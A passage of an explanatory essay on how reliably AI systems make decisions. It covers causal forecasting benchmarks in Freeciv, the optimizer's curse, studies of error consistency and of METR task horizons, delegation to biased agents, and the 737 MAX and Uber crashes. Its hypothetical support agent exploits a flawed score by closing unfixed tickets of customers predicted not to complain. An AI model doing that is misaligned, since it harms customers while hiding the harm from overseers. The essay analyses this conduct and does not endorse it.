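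A forecast is enough to make a decision when the effects of each option are already known. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a ruler who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only the chance of rain, because she already knows what umbrellas do. The ruler needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and even the most accurate weather forecast can't show this. Bail is mostly like the umbrella case, since a judge already knows that a defendant in jail cannot skip his court date. A forecast of which ventures will raise money is enough for someone who bets on the result, but a founder deciding whether to change her product needs to know what effect the change would have.

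Instrumental judgements need a causal forecast, which statisticians distinguish from a conditional one:

- P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in those cases where X happens.
- P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen.

Drivers who are already late tend to choose the back roads, so for a traveller with a flight to catch, the conditional forecast for that route differs from the causal one. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, gives a political example. Suppose voters elect the Democrats in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and it stays bad in 2027. The conditional forecast will then associate a Democratic victory with a bad economy, even if the victory does no harm. A voter who mistook it for a causal forecast could vote against her own interests.

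Success on ordinary questions does not seem to carry over even to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff in late 2026, reports that when the institute tested this about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, as though they had not entirely understood the concept. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess how models compared with an average intelligent person. This is a second-hand account of a test on old models, but the institute is preparing a new test.

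In principle, a machine could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. It would estimate the chance of a bad economy for every combination of the election result and other relevant facts, such as the earlier state of the economy, and then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is more than any human panel would agree to assess, but a machine could assess them all with little computing. The method works only if the list includes every important common cause of the election result and the economy. A machine that leaves one out gets a precise but wrong answer. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

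### Experiments in Freeciv

Causal forecasts about the real world are hard to score. If a government raises a tax, nobody can observe the same country without the rise. In a computer game, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), produced for the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts the state of the game world at intervals up to turn 270.

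Lee and colleagues tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. When told of the change, all nine models in the comparison moved their forecasts closer, on average, to what then happened. The improvements were modest, between 0.013 and 0.062 on the Brier score, and the forecasts could still be poor. In a check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was about 0.17 both without an intervention and with a dummy condition in the prompt. It rose to 0.36 with the real change of government, which is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. Lee and colleagues call these trials a demonstration, too small to measure the models' ability properly.

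A larger experiment followed in October 2026. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven models in 475 Freeciv worlds. Their eleven kinds of intervention included changes to a civilisation's treasury, its attitudes to its neighbours and its leader's personality. For each one they ran the game with and without the change, and scored a model's estimates of the effects as follows:

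score = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|

A perfect set of estimates scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold to the treasury and a model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150/100, or −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect. Chance differences between the two runs of the game limit the attainable score to about 0.39.

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
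|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an expert manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Best attainable | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The table gives results for worlds in which the models could see reports on every civilisation. A score of zero means simple trend extrapolation in the second column and guessing in the third. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at ordinary forecasts but weaker than most at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower a quantity. Most models beat chance on direction, but all eleven scored below zero on size. Even when they had the direction right, between 17% and 35% of their estimates were more than twice the real effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after a dummy edit as after a real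 one. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told something has changed.

Such overreaction would spoil decisions. A program that predicts a gain of 250 from a measure that really brings 100 will give up 200 for it. Li and colleagues observed a case when they let models advise another AI player. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a precautionary tax rise to fund defences against an attack that never came, and the player lost research. Claude Opus 5 did better in another game. It identified that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one and redirected the player's last gold to a single defender, which saved two cities. In a trial in 36 worlds, advice from these two models raised the player's score on average compared with letting it review its own plan. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score, although Kimi K3 was the better forecaster of ordinary events. Those averages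 come from few games, but they fit the view that a model can be better at forecasting events without being better at choosing actions.

The failure also looks partly fixable, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved from −0.60 to 0.13 once it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Nobody has written such a manual for most real decisions. On the other hand, Freeciv's players follow fixed rules, Li and colleagues had to patch the game to make the players' personalities matter, and a model may know more about actual taxes than about taxes in a modified game.

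These experiments also don't show that people do any better. Li and colleagues tested no humans. Lee and colleagues gave ten members of the public 24 ordinary questions about the game, with no interventions, and their combined forecasts were no more accurate than assigning equal probability to every possible answer. People may well overreact to news of a change as badly as the models do. No one has yet tested good human forecasters on the same interventions, which is the comparison that matters most for judgements about means.

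## Does more reasoning make a judgement more dependable?

The models that overestimated the effects of changes in Freeciv might have done better by thinking for longer. Thinking for longer usually means comparing more options and working through more steps for each. An ideal agent would never expect to do worse by doing this if thinking took no time or resources. But real systems make mistakes in their estimates and in their steps, and extra reasoning gives them more chances to make them, even when their objective is exactly what their principal wants.

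### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a medical program compares drug combinations that are equally good. Its estimate of each one's benefit is right on average but contains some random error. The program recommends the combination with the highest estimate, which probably has a large favourable error, so the patient should expect less benefit than the program predicts. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts underappreciated it.

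Their simplest example, which the entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth zero. If each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This excess grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 among 10, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000.

A wide search still helps, because real options differ in value and it finds better ones. The last two columns below assume that the true values also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of one.

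| Options compared | Winner's estimate, if all are truly worth 0 | Winner's estimate, if true values vary | Winner's true value, if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Considering 1,000 options instead of 10 improves the program's choice but makes its estimate of that choice's value less accurate. The true value more than doubles, and so does the overestimate, which rises from 1.09 to 2.29. Smith and Winkler found, in simulation results they corrected in 2007, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart. An option far ahead of the rest can be chosen without being overrated.

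The curse can also lead to the wrong choice, as with the 50 useless remedies, and a longer list makes this more likely. If every drug combination is truly one unit worse than no treatment, and the doctor knows the value of no treatment, the best-looking of three combinations will on average appear 0.15 units worse than no treatment. The best-looking of 1,000 will on average appear 2.24 units better.

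Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, describes the procedure. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how good options of this kind tend to be. She then treats each estimate as evidence, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and chooses by the updated averages. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

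corrected value = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ)

where μ is the average value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard error of the estimate. In the table, τ and σ are both one, so the correction halves every estimate. The winner among 1,000 goes from 4.58 to 2.29, which is its true value on average.

The correction can change the order of the estimates, but only if some are less precise than others. Suppose the program estimates a familiar treatment at 2 units with a standard error of 0.5, and a novel one at 3 with a standard error of 2. With the same prior as before, the correction lowers the familiar treatment's estimate to 1.6 and the novel one's to 0.6.

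The correction depends on an accurate prior and accurate standard errors. If the program assumes that true values have a standard deviation of three when it is really one, it will reduce the estimate for the winner among 1,000 options from 4.58 to only 4.13, instead of 2.29. It will also correct too little if it underestimates its standard errors. The program can estimate the prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used a model of this kind, as did the blogger's own paper a year later. But this method works best when the options resemble one another, and a superior reasoner would be most useful for finding plans unlike any that people have tried.

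A program can also use more reasoning to refine each estimate instead of adding options. Running four times as many independent simulations of a treatment halves the standard error. If the program compares 1,000 equally good options instead of 10, it has to cut the standard error of each estimate by slightly more than half to avoid overrating the winner more than before. That takes about 4.4 times as many simulations per option, or about 440 times as many in total.

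### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Averaging many simulations helps only with errors that differ from one simulation to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, tried to measure how much of a language model's error is of that sort. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

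error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers A in 70% of its attempts and B in the rest. If error is measured by the Brier score, the model's error-incoherence on that question is 70%. If it instead answers B in 70% of attempts, its error-incoherence is only 30%, because most of its error is now bias towards the wrong answer.

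Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model has an error of 0.20, with 0.15 from bias and 0.05 from variance, and a better model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. The error has halved, but error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 60%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, they had to repair real software, and automatic tests checked the result. The researchers also asked models questions such as whether they would resist changes to their training, and trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards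 the lowest point of a mathematical function. These tasks have definite targets, which the method needs because nobody can measure bias without knowing the right answer. The researchers did not think that the training objectives were meaningfully wrong for these tasks, so the bias here is mostly a consistent mistake about how to reach the target, which is a separate problem from consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

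On every task, a model's errors were more incoherent on the questions that made it reason for longer or take more actions. Those questions tend to be harder, so the researchers tested whether difficulty explained the pattern. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning for that question, and did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

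Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. Unusually long reasoning would be a reason to trust an answer less on either explanation. But the two explanations have different implications for how long to let a model think, so anyone deciding that needs to know what happens when someone makes a model think longer.

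Hägele and colleagues tried that as well, by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Accuracy on GPQA went up, and error-incoherence went down slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This causal result is the opposite of the conditional one, in which attempts that happen to run long have less consistent errors. The researchers suspect that larger budgets give models more opportunity to go back and correct themselves, but they also cite several studies in which extended reasoning lowered accuracy.

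The effect of a model's size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly and became the larger source of error. The small models trained to imitate the step-by-step program showed this more clearly. As their size increased, they learned the right target much faster than they learned to reach it consistently.

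In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, RobertM objected that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. He also objected to the word "incoherence", because a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent by the paper's definition, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

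One of the study's researchers, replying in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Another apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team then revised, but defended the paper on the grounds that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in its main comparison. This defence is weak, because one of the two is the experiment with small imitators and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The evidence from actual language models is mixed. His more cautious claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, does fit the results, as does the finding about length, which Hägele and colleagues now call their most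 robust.

For a judgement about means, inconsistent errors are in one respect better than consistent ones, because a user can find them by asking again. If 30 attempts produce five different plans, she knows not to rely on any one of them, whereas 30 identical plans would not reveal a consistent mistake. She can also reduce inconsistent errors by averaging answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. With the invented numbers above, averaging ten independent answers would cut the worse model's error only from 0.20 to 0.155, but the better model's from 0.10 to 0.046, because variance makes up a larger share of the better model's error.

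However, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging repeated attempts is impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. An agent that deletes a company's database, for example, can't do so 32 times and average the results. It can still average its opinions before it acts, unless acting is the only way to find out what the next step should be.

The right remedy also depends on why the errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post by another critic, distinguishes between agents that lost track of something they read earlier, agents that never looked for a fact they needed, and agents that had all the facts but weighed them wrongly. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and seeing how many failures disappear. It does not report running this test, but its author expects forgetting to account for most of the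 effect of length. If that is right, the models need better memory more than better reasoning.

### How errors compound

A plan with many steps can fail at any of them. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. For the same plan to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be 99.99% reliable.

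This arithmetic can make small improvements look large. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Someone testing single steps would barely notice the difference, while someone measuring the length of plans would report a tenfold improvement. Both would be right, but neither result is the chance that a user's 200-step plan will succeed. The first agent would complete it 13% of the time and the second 82%.

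Real plans often leave room to correct mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step plan about 90% of the time. Using extra reasoning to check earlier steps can therefore be more useful than using it to add new ones. Checking is easy when the agent can test code it has written, and much harder when the result of a step appears only months later.

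### METR's time horizons

METR measures how well AI agents cope with long tasks. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent can run. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so it is not an independent measurement.

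News stories usually report the 50% horizon, but a judgement that is wrong half the time isn't dependable. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. A user who can tolerate only one failure in five, rather than one in two, has to cut her tasks to less than a fifth of the length.

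The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how the two horizons are related. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

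probability of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

The measured ratios are lower. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on the model, as cited by a LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

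| Agent or model of failure | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 0.19 |
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) | | | 0.15 |

If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes, two hours more than the reported figure. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon close enough to his prediction, given the noise. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), however, he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which every agent's failure rate fell as the task went on. Hamilton's formula replaces t/T₅₀ in the exponent with (t/T₅₀)ᵏ.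 A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but the values for AI agents cluster around 0.6. With k = 0.6 the ratio is about 0.15, so the measured ratios mostly lie between the two models' predictions.

One possible reason for the decline is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. An agent tends to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks it is still working on after an hour are mostly ones it can do. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. An agent may therefore always complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail others, and a user who could tell which ones it always completes could rely on it for those.

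People's success rates fall differently from AI agents' as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimate of k for humans is about 0.37, so people with the same 50% horizon as an AI agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord suggested in 2025 that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human data combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

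Much useful work needs a success rate of 99% or more, and the uncertainty at that level is far larger. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while k = 0.6 implies less than one minute. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

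### Can anyone still measure the longest tasks?

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos Preview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that this is partly because the set has few very long tasks, and the human working time for many of them is a guess. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test can't measure the limit of an agent's ability when the agent succeeds at almost every task in it.

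The scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 fall within the 2 to 30 minute range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot, so their ratios in the table are rough.

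METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He argues that the horizon at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. The comparison leaves out most of Anthropic's work because the company has not released data of the same quality. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

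METR's new round of measurements, published on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics by training models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. That method is harder to use for decisions such as which line of research to pursue,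 because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

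## Does a better sensor help when the objective is wrong?

An agent that loses track of a long task or picks an overrated option makes mistakes about how to reach a sound objective. A system can also be accurate about everything and still pursue the wrong objective, as the traveller's route program did. These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Here, "sensor" means anything that supplies evidence about the case at hand, such as a camera or a statistical predictor.

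### A support agent that learns who will complain

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to handle support tickets. Every ticket reports a real fault, and the agent either fixes it or closes the ticket unfixed. The agent scores 0 for fixing the fault. If it closes the ticket unfixed, it scores +10 if the customer gives up and −20 if she complains. The two outcomes are equally likely. A customer who gives up loses 10, while one who complains gets the fault fixed and loses nothing.

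The agent can't tell the customers apart, so closing tickets would average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and it fixes everything instead. No customer loses anything, and a manager reading the record would find no fault.

Now the company adds a perfect predictor of complaints. The agent closes the tickets of the half of customers who will give up, without fixing them, and fixes the rest. Its average score rises from 0 to +5, and customers lose 5 on average. The objective is the same as before, but the agent can now exploit the flaw in it.

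Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose this one is right with probability q about both kinds of customer.

1. When it predicts that a customer will give up, closing her ticket scores 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20 on average.
2. That is better than fixing only if q is above 2/3.
3. When it predicts a complaint, closing scores 10 − 30q, which is negative for any predictor better than a coin toss, so the agent fixes the fault.
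4. Above 2/3, then, the agent closes half the tickets, and its average score is (30q − 20)/2 = 15q − 10.
5. A share q of those customers really do give up and lose 10 each, so the average loss over all customers is 0.5 × q × 10 = 5q.

| Predictor's accuracy | Agent's average score | Customers' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.05 | 3.35 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

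The harm jumps from 0 to about 3.3 as accuracy passes 2/3, while the agent's score barely changes. A company that tested the agent with a 65% predictor would find no harm, but could then cause most of the possible harm by upgrading to a predictor two percentage points more accurate.

A better sensor doesn't always make a wrong objective more harmful. If the agent lost only 5 points for a complaint, it would close every ticket when it had no predictor, and customers would lose 5 on average. With a predictor just over 2/3 accurate, it would start fixing the faults of likely complainers, including some customers who would have given up. Customers' average loss would fall to about 3.3, then climb back to 5 as the predictor's accuracy approached 100%.

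### Which repair helps?

The company could subtract customers' losses from the agent's score. Closing a ticket then scores 10 − 10 = 0 if the customer gives up and still −20 if she complains. After a prediction that she will give up, closing averages −20(1 − q), which is worse than fixing unless the predictor is perfect. With a perfect predictor the two options tie, so to make the harm zero at every q, the company should also tell the agent to fix the fault in a tie, or count customers' losses at slightly more than their full value.

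If the objective counts the losses at a fraction w of their value, harm still begins, but only once the sensor's accuracy exceeds 2/(3 − w). At half value that threshold is 80%, compared with 67% when the losses aren't counted at all, and above it the harm jumps straight to 4. A partly corrected objective can therefore look fully corrected until someone improves the sensor.

To see the opposite failure, a right objective with a poor sensor, suppose that some faults in the example clear up by themselves, and that attempting to repair a fault that has gone lowers the corrected score by 2. Closing a ticket whose fault remains lowers it by 10 on average. The agent treats its monitor as infallible, although 30% of the monitor's reports that a fault has gone are wrong. When it gets such a report, the agent closes the ticket, which lowers the score by 3 on average, whereas attempting the repair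 would lower it by 1.4. A better monitor would help, and so would telling the agent the current monitor's true error rate.

| | Right objective | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Good sensor | Bad luck and reasoning mistakes remain | Accurate choices that harm the principal. Correct the objective, or take away the decision or the information |
| Poor sensor | Mistakes that also lower the system's own score. Improve the sensor | Harm that may stay hidden until the sensor improves. Correct the objective first |

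Comparing the agent's expected score with its actual score can help to tell the cases apart. The agent that trusted the monitor expected to lose nothing and lost 3 per ticket, so the comparison would reveal the problem. The agent with the wrong objective and a perfect predictor expects +5 and gets +5, so someone would have to measure what happens to customers to notice anything wrong.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which evaluates information by the utilities of whoever makes the choice. Here the support agent chooses, and its average score never falls as its predictor improves. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a principal's payoff falls from about 0.71 to 0 when an agent with different tastes becomes fully informed. In such a case, the principal does best to tell the agent nothing. A company that could not change how the support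 agent is scored would have the same reason to withhold the predictor.

### Can enough information make up for a biased objective?

In the ticket example, no amount of information makes the agent harmless again, because customers are never better off with an unfixed fault. Often, though, two parties agree about the clear cases and disagree only about the doubtful ones. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses this situation. One of its examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and, for many of them, a social worker decides whether to investigate. In the example, the social worker knows things that the algorithm doesn't, but investigates too rarely because investigating is a burden to him.

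Some invented numbers show how her result works. An investigation costs the agency 4, and a missed case costs it 10, so the agency wants to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 40%. The social worker investigates only above 60%. A report arrives with a 70% chance of being true, so without further information both would investigate, at a cost of 4. What happens when the social worker learns more depends on how much he learns:

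- If a visit moves his estimate to 65% or 75%, he still investigates either way, and the cost stays at 4.
- If it moves his estimate to 50% or 90%, with equal probability, he drops the case at 50%, where the agency would have gone on. The average cost rises to 4.5.
- If it moves his estimate to 20% a third of the time and 95% otherwise, he drops the case only where the agency would have dropped it too. The average cost falls to 3.3.

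A moderately better sensor made the biased decision-maker's choices worse for the agency, but a much better one made them better than choices made with no information. Xu proves that delegating strictly benefits the principal only if she would make the same choice as the agent after seeing each piece of information he might receive. Xu also proves that a better-informed agent never leaves the principal worse off if she can still decide for herself, so the damage arises when she has to delegate. The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias and how good his information is, but a company may know neither about its software.

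### When should a biased expert still decide?

Letting a biased expert decide can be better than the obvious precaution of asking for advice and keeping the decision. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a principal should delegate the decision rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her own uncertainty.

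Suppose the support agent also sets refunds. The fair refund is equally likely to be any sum from $0 to $100, and the agent can work it out but the manager can't. The agent's score depends partly on customers' ratings, so it scores best by paying $10 too much. The company's loss is the square of the error, so large errors count for more.

If the agent decides, every refund is $10 too high, which gives a squared error of 100. If it only advises, and chooses its advice to raise its score, the manager cannot believe an exact figure, because she would subtract $10 and the agent would then do better to add $20. The most informative message she can believe is whether the fair sum is below or above $30. She then pays the middle of that range, $15 or $65. The cutoff is $30 because an agent that sees a fair sum of $30 prefers to pay $40, which is equally far from both payments, so it gains nothing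 by giving the wrong message. The manager's average squared error is about 308, roughly three times the error when the biased agent decides.

With a bias of $30, the manager can't believe any message about the range. She pays $50 every time and loses 833 on average, while delegation would lose 900, so she should keep the decision. The break-even bias is about $29. By the same reasoning, she has no case for delegating the original tickets. Even without the agent's knowledge of who will complain, the manager knows that fixing the fault is never worse for the customer.

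Dessein's result has conditions that matter for machines. It assumes that the adviser shades its advice to get its way. If the agent reported the fair refund, the manager could pay it and lose nothing. It also assumes that she knows the bias. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found that when the bias is uncertain, keeping control and asking for advice can be better than delegating.

A manager can also delegate but limit the options, for instance by letting the support agent set refunds but not close tickets before the problem is fixed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this choice in a laboratory. A worker knew which of three projects suited the circumstances, and the manager could take advice, delegate, or delegate with some projects ruled out. In their design, a manager who delegates should leave the choice open if interests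 conflict less than 30% of the time, rule out one project if they conflict between 30% and about 48% of the time, and allow no choice if they conflict more often than that. The managers who delegated did set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But many managers kept the decision and relied on advice, which worked better than the simplest theory predicts because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed.

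Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems whose objectives and beliefs are both uncertain. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She expects 2 from opening it, so she always does. Bob can first rule out one value the box doesn't contain, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 more or 3 less than hers, again with equal probability. His choices would earn her 2.33 on average if he shared her payoffs, but with his own payoffs they earn her 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should keep the decision, though the difference is small.

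Small changes to such an example reverse the answer, so Herrmann and colleagues reject a single standard of "aligned enough". They prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and values would lead her to share its preferences among all the available actions. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. She can reasonably use a noticeably misaligned agent if it is much more accurate than she is, or if it can take good actions that she can't. The proof assumes ideal reasoners who maximise expected utility, so real systems could fall short in further ways.

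### The 737 MAX crashes

Accidents show how hard it can be to tell a bad sensor from a bad decision rule. Boeing's 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when it detected a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing intended this to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157 people.

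Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them, that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. That sensor was miscalibrated, and maintenance had failed to detect the fault. Its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the crew tried to counter it.

The first failure was in perception, because a faulty sensor showed the nose as too high. If the nose really had been too high, pushing it down would have been reasonable, so the purpose of MCAS did not bring the aircraft down. A correct reading would have prevented the activation. But the software also treated the reading as certain, which is a failure of prediction, like that of the medical program that relied on a useless test. Software that compared the reading with another source, or treated the crew's resistance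 as evidence of a broken sensor, could have stopped in time even with the same faulty sensor.

The design relied on the pilots to correct such errors. Arkansas Online (2019) reports that the investigators faulted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that multiple alerts overwhelmed the crew. More accurate perception would have prevented this crash, but several other changes might have too.

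### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The official report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened in between. (The NTSB is the American federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

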